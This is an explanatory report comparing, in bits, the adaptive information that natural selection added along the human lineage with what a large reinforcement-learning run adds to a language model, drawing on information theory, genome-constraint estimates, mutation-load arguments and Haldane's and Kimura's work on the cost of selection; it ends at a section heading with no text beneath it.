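# How much adaptive information human evolution and a large reinforcement-learning run each accumulate

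## What is being compared and how information is measured

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both change a system based on outcomes. In natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning to improve their models at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

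In both cases, the feedback gives little detail about what caused the outcome. An early death does not show which of an animal's thousands of genes contributed to it, if any did, and a reward of zero for a wrong proof does not show which line was wrong. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a common unit for measuring how much information such feedback can add to a system. That unit is the bit, the information gained by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities.

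The comparison here sets the human line of descent, since its split from the line leading to chimpanzees, against a single large reinforcement-learning run on a language model. Each side comes down to a product:

- information from selection = number of generations × bits per generation
- information from reward = number of episodes × bits per episode

An episode is one complete attempt by the model at one task, ending in a reward. Each total is the number of generations or episodes multiplied by the bits gained in each, but "bits per generation" and "bits per episode" can each refer to several quantities that differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody appears to have published the two estimates side by side, so the comparison here relies on calculations from published inputs, labelled "own arithmetic".

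### The two processes

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, a long molecule that cells copy and pass on. One copy of the human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters called nucleotides, each of which is A, C, G or T. A mutation is a change in that sequence, such as a copying error that replaces an A with a G. Selection makes some of the variants produced by mutation more common and others rarer.

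Chance can also spread a variant through a population or eliminate it, because some individuals leave many offspring and others none for reasons unconnected with their genes. This effect, called drift, is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads tends to stray further from a half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. Real populations crash, recover and breed unevenly, so a head count is a poor guide to the strength of drift. Geneticists instead use the effective population size, or Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same drift as the real one. For humans, Ne is far smaller than the number of people alive. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, assume about 10,000 in an illustrative calculation.

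A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text, which produces the base model that reinforcement learning starts from. In each episode of reinforcement learning, the model receives a task, generates its reasoning and answer token by token, and gets a score at the end. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this score as usually a single number, often just success or failure, for an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

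A policy gradient is the standard way of turning that number into a change of weights. The "policy" is the model's rule for choosing tokens, and the "gradient" is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make an attempt more likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 research post from Thinking Machines Lab, writes the update as G = S × Adv. S is the direction, which depends only on the attempt. Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt scored than expected, and is the only part that depends on the reward. In a common version, the model tries the same problem several times, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25 (own arithmetic). If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Because the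 reward affects the update only through the advantage, the post estimates that each attempt provides roughly one bit of information at most.

### Which lineage, and from when

Humans and their extinct relatives are called hominins. Informal discussion of this topic tends to speak of "hominid evolution", but "hominid" is a broader term. The Australian Museum gives the definitions now in common use, under which hominids are all the great apes, living and extinct, including humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, orang-utans and their immediate ancestors.

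The main case here is the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees. This choice is partly practical, since biologists can compare the human genome with those of living apes and estimate what changed on the human side. It also matches the reinforcement-learning run fairly well. The ape at the split was already a capable animal with a genome long shaped by selection, just as a base model is already competent before reinforcement learning begins. Counting from these starting points excludes both the genetic information the ape inherited and what the base model learned from text.

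Estimates of when the split happened vary. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dates it to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, a 2021 review, gives a wider range: 5 to 7 million years from earlier molecular work, 6 to 7 million from fossils, at least 7 to 8 million in one later analysis, and 10.6 million in another that applied the mutation rates of non-human apes. The review also reports signs that the two ancestral populations kept interbreeding for some time, in which case the split has no single date. This report uses 5.5 to 6.3 million years as its main case because that range comes from the most complete genomes. The oldest estimate would nearly double the number of generations (own arithmetic), a modest uncertainty for this subject.

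Other starting points are defensible. A comparison covering all great apes would start much earlier and follow several branches instead of one line. Starting with the genus *Homo* shortens the period to between two and three million years, and starting with *Homo sapiens* shortens it to a few hundred thousand. The number of generations shrinks in proportion to the period, but the adaptive information may not, because selection may have been faster in some periods than in others.

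### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For an outcome with possible values 1 to n and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a nucleotide that is equally likely to be any of the four letters has an entropy of two bits. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, calculates the entropy at position 28 of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* whose product helps to build proteins. Among 33 known versions of the gene, 5 have an A there, 17 a C, 5 a G and 6 a T. The entropy is 1.765 bits, slightly below the maximum of two, and always guessing C would do better than chance.

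Information is a reduction in entropy, or uncertainty. At position 41 of the same gene, the uncertainty is 1.795 bits. Learning that position 28 holds an A reduces it to 0.72 bits, a gain of a little over one bit. Averaged over all four letters at position 28, the gain is 0.64 bits. This average is the mutual information of the two positions, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the letter at position 41 and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the letter at position 28 is known.

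The remaining tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a distribution ψ and a baseline φ over the same outcomes u,

D(ψ‖φ) = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)]

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If all outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, it equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. A random nucleotide has 2 bits of entropy and position 28 has 1.765, so the relative entropy at position 28 is 0.235 bits (own arithmetic).

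### Capacity, delivered information and retained information

This report distinguishes three quantities. Capacity is the most information that a genome or a set of weights could store. Delivered information is an upper limit on the information that outcomes (survival and reproduction, or rewards) could convey to the system. Retained information is what selection or training left in the genome or weights.

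A gene with two variants, a and A, has a capacity of one bit because it can be in one of two states. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, the essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* counts this as three bits of selection pressure, because going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings. On that count, the generation's deaths could deliver at most three bits to the whole genome. If the other 14 children died by accident, their deaths carried no information about this gene, and the retained information is zero. But if carriers of A survive slightly more often, and many copies of the population evolve separately for hundreds of generations, A might end up as the prevailing variant in 90% of them, compared with 50% if the gene made no difference to survival. The retained information would then be 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits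 (own arithmetic).

In the machine example, a base model guesses at random among 16 possible answers to a question, one of which is correct. Storing the correct answer takes log₂ 16, or four bits, of capacity. The first guess earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/16 and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 identifies the answer and provides four bits, while a reward of 0 rules out one of the 16 candidates and provides 0.09 bits. The first episode therefore provides 0.34 bits on average (own arithmetic), well under the one bit that a right-or-wrong score could provide if both results were equally likely. Further guesses provide more, but the rewards can never provide more than four bits in total about this question. Multiplying the number of episodes by the bits per episode therefore gives an upper bound, which is loose wherever a run repeats questions.

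There are two legitimate ways to measure how much information the model retains, and they measure different things. Suppose training stops when the model gives the correct answer half the time and spreads its other guesses evenly over the remaining fifteen answers. Its answers have then moved 1.05 bits away from the base model's (own arithmetic). But anyone who could read its probabilities would see which answer stands out and so recover all four bits.

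A model can retain far less information from training than it has capacity to hold. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) studied low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trained numbers added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number on a small model by making adapters memorise random tokens. They then trained an adapter with 2.2 million such numbers to do three-digit addition. At two bits each, it had room for over four million bits (own arithmetic). Reinforcement learning left about 57 bits in it that were specific to the 2,000 training examples. That count excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, so it is not the total that training left behind.

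### Genetic information as a departure from neutrality

One way to estimate the information retained in a real genome is to count the positions where selection removes most changes and credit each with two bits, but this can greatly overstate the total. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this with a theoretical genome of five million letters, in which each letter's effect on fitness (expected reproductive success) depends on every other letter. Evolution starts from a random sequence and stops when no single change would be an improvement, which takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Selection now acts against change at every position, so the count gives ten million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start. Measuring the departure from randomness instead gives about 24 bits (own arithmetic),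 because about one in 15 million possible sequences is a stopping point. Real genomes are far less interdependent, but the example rules out site-counting as a definition of retained information, though it may still be useful as a rough guide.

Hledík and colleagues imagine rerunning evolution under identical conditions. The reruns would produce the same letters at sites where selection strongly favours particular ones, while mutation and drift would make the other sites vary. They define genetic information as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with selection and the neutral distribution without it. If selection fixes exactly n letters and leaves the rest to chance, this gives the expected 2n bits. Unlike counting sites, the definition also accounts for selection's partial influence. In *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, de Vladar and Barton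 (2011) had earlier described selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA. They use the same quantity with its sign reversed, as an entropy that is highest under neutrality and falls as selection concentrates populations in otherwise improbable states.

Outcomes of what, though? Hledík and colleagues apply the definition at three levels:

- **Population, D(X).** The outcome is the full set of frequencies of every genotype (every distinct genetic sequence) in the population.
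- **Genotype, D(G).** The outcome is the genotype of one individual picked at random.
- **Phenotype, D(Z).** The outcome is an observable trait of that individual, such as its height or whether it has a disease.

They prove that D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z). Selection changes which population states arise, but once the state is given, picking an individual at random works the same way with or without selection. The pick therefore adds no divergence, and it gives only a partial view of the state, so D(G) cannot exceed D(X). Some effects of selection may not show up in D(G) at all, because selection can reduce the variety within populations while leaving the average frequencies unchanged. The same argument applies from genotype to phenotype, since a given genotype produces its traits in the same way with or without selection. Divergence is lost at this step through noise, as when two genotypes often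 yield the same height, and through selection on traits other than the one under study.

One of their simulations illustrates the levels and shows how thinly information can be spread across a genome. In a population of 40, each genome had 1,000 positions with two possible variants, and selection mildly favoured one variant at every position. The effect at any single position was slight, 0.088 bits, but the trait they tracked, the number of favoured variants an individual carried, ended up 88 bits from its neutral distribution. A survey looking for strongly selected positions in such a genome would have found none. Because of how the levels are ordered, any upper bound on D(X) also limits the other two. They prove such a bound, which grows with population size and with the variation in fitness.

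The result depends heavily on the neutral baseline. Over a long enough period, with mutation equally likely in both directions, the baseline for a two-variant gene is fifty-fifty and selection can contribute at most one bit. But in a population of 100 with one copy of each gene per individual, a single new mutation has only a one in a hundred chance of spreading to the whole population by luck alone. If selection makes that spread certain, the formula of Hledík and colleagues gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits (own arithmetic), even though the gene can store only one. This is because the formula's divergence measures how unlikely the outcome was from that particular start, whereas capacity depends on the number of states a gene can be in. An estimate of bits per favoured mutation that spread therefore doesn't measure storage, and adding it to a figure that does would be a mistake.

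### The counterpart in training

This definition is difficult to apply to a language model. Without selection, a population still changes through mutation and drift, but without differences in reward, a model doesn't change at all, because every advantage is zero. Its neutral outcome is therefore one exact set of weights, and the KL divergence of any other set from a single point is infinite. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) describe a related difficulty in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* Whatever a network has learned from its training data must be in its weights, but a trained network is a deterministic map, and standard measures of information can fail for such a map.

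The way around this problem is to measure how much the final weights reveal about the rewards. Suppose someone knows the base model, the tasks and every attempt, but not the rewards. The retained information is the amount by which studying the trained weights would reduce their uncertainty about the rewards. This is the mutual information between weights and rewards, given everything else they know. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) uses the same construction for ordinary supervised training, with the training labels in place of the rewards. The measure is also closer to the genetic definition than it looks, because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, as *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017) notes for the weights of a simple network and the rule it has to learn. It compares how two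 things occur jointly with how they would occur if they were independent. Here, that means comparing training in which the rewards affect the weights with training in which they do not.

The exact weights of a trained model could reveal the score of nearly every attempt, including scores that never affect the model's answers. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) therefore separates the information in the weights from the information the network uses when it makes predictions. In the sixteen-answer example, the weights held four bits and the network used 1.05 bits. This distinction corresponds to the one between genotype and phenotype, and the same inequality holds for a similar reason. Behaviour depends on the rewards only through the weights, so it cannot reveal more about the rewards than the weights do. Divergence in behaviour is also easier to measure than divergence in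 weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models from people's preferences, describes a frozen copy of the initial model that scores the same text as the model in training, so that a KL penalty can limit how far the two diverge. The population level has no obvious counterpart in training, because a run normally ends with one model rather than a varied population.

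A fair comparison therefore has to compare capacity with capacity, a ceiling on delivered information with another such ceiling, and retained information with retained information, while treating storage and behaviour separately. The starting points also have to match, so additions since the split from chimpanzees should be compared with additions since the base model. The easiest mistake is to compare the capacity of a human genome, about six billion bits at two bits a letter, with one bit for each episode of a training run. Evolution would come out far ahead, but the margin would not depend on how much selection had done.

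## How much information the human genome holds

The human genome has roughly three billion letters and could store two bits in each, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues treat this as the conceivable maximum and expect the true content to be far lower, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. A better estimate depends on how many letters matter to survival and reproduction, and how many bits each of those letters holds. Biologists have argued about the first number since an initial estimate in 2002, but the second adds more uncertainty to the estimate.

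### The functional share

Published estimates of how much of the genome is functional run from about 3% to 80%, largely because researchers define "functional" differently. ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, tested DNA for biochemical activity, such as being copied into RNA or having proteins attach to it. By 2012, about 80% of the genome had shown activity in at least one of its tests. Rands, Meader and colleagues object in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) that this figure depends on which experiments researchers run and where they set the statistical cutoff.

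Activity is also poor evidence that DNA holds information. A stretch of human DNA that does only what a random stretch would do holds none, however active it is. Experimenters have measured how strongly random sequences drive gene expression in yeast and bacteria, and Hledík and colleagues cite such measurements as a way to observe the neutral baseline.

The alternative is to look for traces of selection. Mutations occur in both useful and useless DNA, but organisms whose useful DNA is damaged leave fewer descendants, so useful sequences change more slowly. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls this a strong survivorship bias. Positions where selection removes most changes are called constrained sites, and researchers find them by comparing species.

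Rands and colleagues studied the spacing of insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters of DNA. They aligned the human genome with that of another mammal and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions or deletions. If selection did not affect these mutations, the distances would follow a predictable distribution, and few of them would be very long. Real alignments contain many more long stretches without insertions or deletions, and the excess gives the amount of constrained sequence, in which selection removes these mutations.

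The estimate depends on which species is compared with humans. Humans share about 111 million constrained letters with horses, 101 million with dogs, and 69 million with mice. Rands and colleagues attribute the decline to turnover, in which stretches of DNA gain or lose function over time, leaving distant relatives with less functional DNA in common. By extrapolating to zero evolutionary distance, they estimated that 253 million letters are constrained in humans today, or 8.2% of the genome, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2%.

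That extrapolation is the weak point because it assumes a constant rate of turnover within each class of DNA. They acknowledge that overestimating the rate would inflate the total. An earlier calculation from the same group's data had suggested 10 to 15%, and they attribute the excess largely to badly aligned sequence.

Other surveys examine individual letters. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) compared humans with 33 other mammals and found 215 million letters in constrained stretches, about 7% of the genome. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) used the Zoonomia project's data from 240 species and identified 101 million letters, or 3.5% of the genome, with the strongest signs of constraint. It also cited a companion estimate that about 13% of the genome is under some constraint.

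Comparisons across all mammals can miss DNA that became useful more recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found regulatory sequences constrained only in primates, and genetic data from 141,456 people suggest that selection still acts against mutations in these sequences.

The table converts these shares to bits at the maximum rate of two per letter (own arithmetic).

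| What the estimate counts | Letters | Bits at two per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3.0 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Biochemically active DNA, ENCODE (about 80%) | 2.4 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Some constraint across mammals (about 13%) | 370 million | 740 million |
| Constrained in humans today, Rands and colleagues (8.2%) | 253 million | 506 million |
| Constrained stretches, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (7%) | 215 million | 430 million |
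| Strongest constraint across mammals (3.5%) | 101 million | 201 million |
| Constrained in both humans and mice (2.2%) | 69 million | 138 million |

The constraint-based estimates, except for the deliberately narrow ones in the last two rows, are within a factor of two of one another. About half a billion bits, or 63 megabytes, is a fair central figure for this method. Peck and Waxman, who argue against the method, get a similar 49 megabytes when they apply it to at least 7% of the genome.

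### Why a constrained site usually holds less than two bits

A site holds two bits only if exactly one letter works there and selection is strong enough to keep that letter in place. Many constrained sites hold less, because more than one letter works or selection is too weak.

Even in genes that code for proteins, several letters often work equally well at the same position. Cells read these genes in groups of three letters, and the 64 possible groups could encode six bits. But each group specifies only one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal, which takes at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, or under 1.5 bits per letter (own arithmetic).

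The method of Rands and colleagues widens this gap. Deleting one letter from a gene changes how every group after it is read, so selection may remove deletions of a letter even when replacing it with any other letter does no harm. The method counts such a letter as constrained, although its identity carries no information.

The exact sequence seems to matter even less in regulatory DNA. Proteins that switch genes on and off attach to short DNA sequences, and Rands and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that many of these sequences can change without losing their function. Some proteins bind at different places near the same gene in different species, apparently with the same effect. A position where either of two letters works equally well holds one bit.

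Selection can also favour a single letter without guaranteeing it. If the favoured letter appeared in 90% of reruns of evolution and the other three were equally likely in the rest, the site would hold 1.37 bits. At 70% it would hold 0.64 bits (own arithmetic). For a gene with two variants, Hledík and colleagues calculate how the amount of information depends on the strength of selection. It rises most steeply where the population size multiplied by the variant's fitness advantage is about one. For a human effective population size of 10,000, that means an advantage of about one part in 10,000 (own arithmetic). At sites with smaller advantages, genetic drift largely determines the outcome.

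The average information per constrained site is unknown. If it were one bit, which is only a guess, the half-billion-bit figure would fall to about 250 million bits.

### Information spread too thinly to detect

Counting constrained sites can also miss information that is spread thinly across many sites, as in the simulation by Hledík and colleagues. About 92% of the genome, or 2.75 billion sites, shows no constraint by the measure of Rands and colleagues. Suppose selection raises the chance of finding the favoured letter at each of these sites from 25%, the random level, to 30%. Each site then holds 0.009 bits, and together they hold 25 million bits. If the chance rises to 40% instead, each site holds 0.08 bits and the total is about 215 million bits (own arithmetic).

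Such weak selection would be very hard to detect in a survey. Under the standard theory, even the sites biased to 40% would change at about 95% of the neutral rate (own arithmetic). Rands and colleagues estimate the neutral rate from old repetitive DNA in the same genomes, so they would mistake a slight slowing across the whole genome for neutral change.

Hledík and colleagues give a reason to take the possibility seriously. Selection may act on a fairly small number of high-level traits, each influenced by sites scattered across the genome, so selection on any single site would be weak. The amount of information depends heavily on the size of the bias. At 26% instead of 30%, the estimate falls from 25 million bits to about one million (own arithmetic). The thinly spread information could therefore be trivial or could rival the information in the constrained part of the genome, and comparing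 species is a poor way to tell which.

### When the value of one letter depends on the others

All these adjustments treat each site separately. Peck and Waxman's objection is based on epistasis, which means that one site's effect depends on the letters at other sites. In their extreme example, ten million apparent bits shrink to about 24, and the reasoning behind it also shows how far the objection might apply to real genomes.

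Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s. In its most interactive form, the effect of each letter in a genome depends on every other letter, and each possible genome has its own fitness, drawn at random. A genome of L letters has 3L neighbours that differ from it by one letter, so the chance that it is fitter than all of them is 1/(3L + 1). Evolution that proceeds by single-letter improvements stops when it reaches such a genome.

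There are therefore many stopping points, and a population starting from a random genome of L letters reaches one after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations. This is about 17 mutations for the five-million-letter genome in the example, and only about 23 for a genome of three billion letters.

To measure the information in bits, Peck and Waxman treat evolution as a way of sending messages. A sender chooses which genomes will be fit, lets a population evolve until it stops, and passes the final genome to a receiver, who looks it up in a shared codebook. If there are V possible stopping points, the sender cannot control which one the population will reach, so the codebook has to give all V the same meaning. The number of distinct messages is then 4^L/V, and the genome carries

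2L − log₂ V bits

If the letters of the genome don't interact, there is one stopping point. Selection changes about 3.75 million of the five million letters to reach it, and the genome carries the full ten million bits. With maximal interaction, the number of stopping points, V, is about 4^L/(3L + 1), where L is the number of letters, and the genome carries only log₂(3L + 1), or 24 bits. For a genome of human size, the same formula gives 33 bits, while counting sites gives six billion bits (own arithmetic).

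Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. Halving the human count of 506 million bits would require 2 to the power of 253 million equally attainable stopping points, or roughly one free two-way choice for each constrained site (own arithmetic). Binding sites that do the same job can differ between species, which suggests that alternatives are common, so a reduction that large is believable.

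Interactions between DNA letters are unlikely to reduce the genome's information to a few dozen bits. Rands and colleagues cite experiments in which human enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, largely produced the expected pattern of activity in the hearts of mouse embryos. Two mammalian enhancers worked in zebrafish, even though non-mammalian vertebrates have no counterpart to them. If the effect of each letter depended on every other letter, DNA moved into another species would rarely keep its function.

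Peck and Waxman also object to measuring information by counting constrained sites for other reasons. A sudden change of climate can make an organism less well adapted while its constrained sites stay the same. When a beneficial variant is spreading, its site temporarily becomes more variable, so the count can fall while adaptation improves. And if two species had identical bodies and behaviour, but one used twice as many letters to encode them, that species would appear to hold twice the information.

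Peck and Waxman prefer a measure close to log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and Q is the number at least as fit as the one in question. This avoids these problems, but applying it to a genome requires knowing how its fitness compares with that of every alternative, and even ten sites allow more than a million combinations. They suggest using observable traits instead, and expect a typical organism to hold "thousands of bits (or more)", an estimate broad enough to be consistent with almost any figure under discussion.

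### Mutation load and the 25-megabyte bound

One can estimate the amount of functional DNA that selection could protect from mutation, instead of searching for that DNA directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried this in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (November 2007) and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes.

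Yudkowsky's argument combined a limit on selection with a mutation rate. He assumed that selection gives a mammal population about one bit of information per generation, equivalent to removing half the offspring, and that copying errors occur at a rate of about one per 100 million DNA letters per generation. He then applied the rule of thumb "one mutation, one death", which holds that mild and severe harmful mutations each cause one death in the long run, because a mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. With 100 million functional letters, each copy of the genome acquires an average of one new harmful mutation per generation. Yudkowsky took this to be the most that selection could remove, so he capped the functional genome at 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

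Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his argument, but the results did not support the bound. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program to run faster and found that the amount of sustainable information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with the inverse as Yudkowsky's argument implied. In one run with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 sites and a mutation rate of 0.005 per site, selection kept about 947 sites intact, compared with the roughly 200 that the inverse relationship would have allowed (own arithmetic).

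According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the error was overlooking that one death can remove many mutations at once. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, their totals typically differ from the average by about √N. Removing the half of the population with the most mutations then lowers the average by roughly √N.

If all three billion letters were functional, each copy of the genome would acquire about 30 new harmful mutations per generation. Selection could keep pace once the average number reached about 900, a tiny fraction of three billion (own arithmetic). This depends on sexual reproduction, which reshuffles mutations so that some individuals carry many and others few. When one commenter changed the program to asexual reproduction, the plain inverse relationship returned.

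The simulation overstates how efficiently selection works, because it ranks every individual by its number of mutations and removes exactly the worse half. In nature, luck decides many deaths. A common alternative is to assume that each mutation reduces expected reproduction by its own small percentage. The average individual's fitness is then e^−U times that of a mutation-free individual, where U is the number of new harmful mutations per birth. This reduction in fitness is called the mutation load.

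If every mutation at the 253 million constrained sites were harmful, each child would have about five new harmful mutations (U ≈ 5), counting both copies of the genome. If a mutation-free couple needed only two children to keep the population steady, an average couple would need more than 300 (own arithmetic). Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist, used similar reasoning in 2017, allowing for harmless mutations in functional DNA, and concluded that no more than 25% of the human genome can be functional.

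Benjamin Galeota-Sprung, Paul Sniegowski and Warren Ewens replied in 2020 that the test should be whether the fittest people who actually exist would need an implausible number of children, rather than whether a mutation-free person would, since such a person is exceedingly unlikely ever to exist. If the ENCODE share of 80% is used and every mutation there is assumed to be harmful, U is about 48. If each mutation lowers expected reproduction by 0.1%, people carry an average of 48,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 220. Someone three standard deviations below that average would have roughly twice the average number of children, which is unremarkable. If each mutation lowers expected reproduction by 1%, the same calculation gives eight times the average (own arithmetic). The limit therefore depends on how harmful typical mutations are, and it is very weak if most are very mild.

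Measurements of constraint also contradict the 25-megabyte bound. The low end of Rands and colleagues' range, 220 million letters, is more than twice what Yudkowsky allowed. The strictest Zoonomia count, 101 million letters, is close to his figure only because of where the researchers set their threshold.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew his calculation, but he stood by the older ideas it was built on. The biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that selection mostly maintains existing information and that species reached their information ceiling long ago. The failed simulations don't settle whether such a ceiling exists, but they remove the reason for placing it at 25 megabytes and show that any calculation of it has to account for sexual reproduction.

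### How much of the stock is older than the human lineage

Most of this information was already in place when the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Rands and colleagues estimate that constrained protein-coding DNA turns over with a half-life of about 1.3 billion years. For constrained non-coding DNA, which makes up most of the constrained genome, the half-life is about 127 million years. The 5.5 to 6.3 million years since the split are about a twentieth of the non-coding half-life. At a constant rate of turnover, around 3% of today's constrained non-coding DNA would have become constrained on the human line, or seven to eight million letters, which could hold about 15 million bits (own arithmetic).

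This figure is only a rough estimate, because it extends the turnover model to a much shorter period than any Rands and colleagues tested. A stretch of DNA can also become constrained without any change to its own letters, if a change elsewhere gives it a use. And selection can rewrite letters in a gene that was already functional, which this calculation leaves out. Still, about 97% of the constrained DNA appears to have been inherited from earlier ancestors, so the total amount doesn't measure what selection added during hominin evolution.

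## Limits on how fast natural selection adds information

The amount of information that selection added in the human lineage depends on how much one generation of births and deaths can add to a genome. Published limits range from a small fraction of a bit to about 10,000 bits per generation. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how much information a single death can add, and much less comes from disagreement about how many such deaths a population can sustain.

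### Haldane's count of selective deaths

The earliest limit was in deaths, not bits. In *The cost of natural selection* (1957), J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, asked what it takes for a favourable variant to reach fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. Every line of descent without the variant has to end, and the carriers have to produce enough offspring to fill the gaps. Suppose that individuals without the variant leave a fraction s fewer offspring, and that the variant has reached frequency p in a population of N. The number of deaths per generation that help it to spread, which Haldane called selective deaths, is then

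s(1 − p)N

A child who is never born counts the same as one who dies.

Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, gives the example of 1,000 organisms with one copy of the genome each. One of them carries a new variant, and the rest leave 1% fewer offspring. About ten selective deaths occur in the first generation. If s were twice as large, there would be twice as many deaths per generation, but the variant would take half as long to spread. The total therefore hardly depends on s. Since p grows by about sp(1 − p) per generation, the selective deaths needed to take the variant from a starting frequency p₀ to fixation add up to

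N × ln(1/p₀)

In Nelson's example that is 6.9 times the population, or 6,900 deaths.

Humans carry two copies of the genome, which can raise the total number of selective deaths needed for a variant to spread. For a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population if one copy gives the full benefit, 18.4 times if one copy gives half, and about 10,000 times if the benefit requires two copies. Haldane took 30 times the population as typical and supposed that a species could sustain selective deaths of about 10% of its members per generation. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives one substitution every 300 generations. Several variants can spread at the same time, but the 10% is then divided among them, so the average rate stays the same.

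Critics have objected to both the reasoning and the 10% figure. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report the mathematician William Feller's point that the cost could be much lower, because Haldane neglected how selection changes the population. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2023) point out that Haldane also mistakenly compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every favourable variant, rather than with the best individual alive.

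In one of Nelson's illustrations, 10,000 variants are spreading at once, each giving a 1% reproductive advantage, and the average individual lacks the benefit of 1,000 of them. An individual benefiting from all 10,000 would have more than 23,000 times as many offspring as the average one, which Nelson considers implausible for mammals. But if the variants are inherited independently, the number an individual lacks has a standard deviation of only 30. Someone three standard deviations better than average would then have about 2.5 times the average number of offspring (own arithmetic). Comparing the average with the best individuals likely to exist, rather than with an ideal one, also weakened the mutation-load argument about the functional share of the genome.

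Correcting the comparison did not remove the limit. According to Matheson and colleagues, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived nearly the same limit in 1971 from the fact that organisms can produce only so many surplus offspring. Haldane's figure of 10% for selective deaths was an assumption he made without evidence, and later writers repeated it. Matheson and colleagues tested it on data from 517 genotypes of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, grown in eight combinations of climate, watering and crowding. They took the death rate of the best-surviving genotype as the unavoidable minimum and counted any excess among the others as selective. The proportion of deaths that were selective was much higher than Haldane had supposed, which would allow much faster adaptation. The result casts doubt on the 10% but does not give a figure for humans, because the plants were not growing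 in natural conditions and a plant that produces many seeds is a poor guide to humans.

### Kimura's conversion into bits

Motoo Kimura, a geneticist who later proposed that most molecular evolution is neutral, turned Haldane's deaths into information. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic state would arise by chance. A variant at frequency p that has no effect on fitness has a probability p of reaching fixation through drift alone. If selection makes fixation certain, the information gained is

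log₂(1/p) bits

For a variant that starts at one in 10,000, this is 13.3 bits.

The formula is the same as Haldane's ln(1/p₀), except for the base of the logarithm. According to de Vladar and Barton, Kimura recognised that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained by fixing the variant. In the simplest case, where each individual has one copy of the genome, selection therefore adds 1.44 bits for a number of selective deaths equal to the whole population. If selective deaths equal 10% of the population each generation, selection adds 0.14 bits per generation. Over Haldane's 300 generations per substitution, the 13.3 bits come to 0.04 bits per generation (own arithmetic).

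Kimura's formula gives more bits the rarer the variant was at the start, which is a strong objection to calling its result the amount of information created. Peck and Waxman prefer a measure that depends on the number of possible types of organism. If there are only two types, with and without the variant, finding the fitter one supplies at most log₂ 2, or one bit, however rare it was. By that measure, 12.3 of the 13.3 bits are an artefact of the variant's starting frequency.

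The excess reflects how unlikely this population was to end up with the variant without selection. Kimura's figure is therefore useful for estimating how much selection was needed in a given period, but not for measuring how much information is stored.

### Worden's speed limit and the effect of recombination

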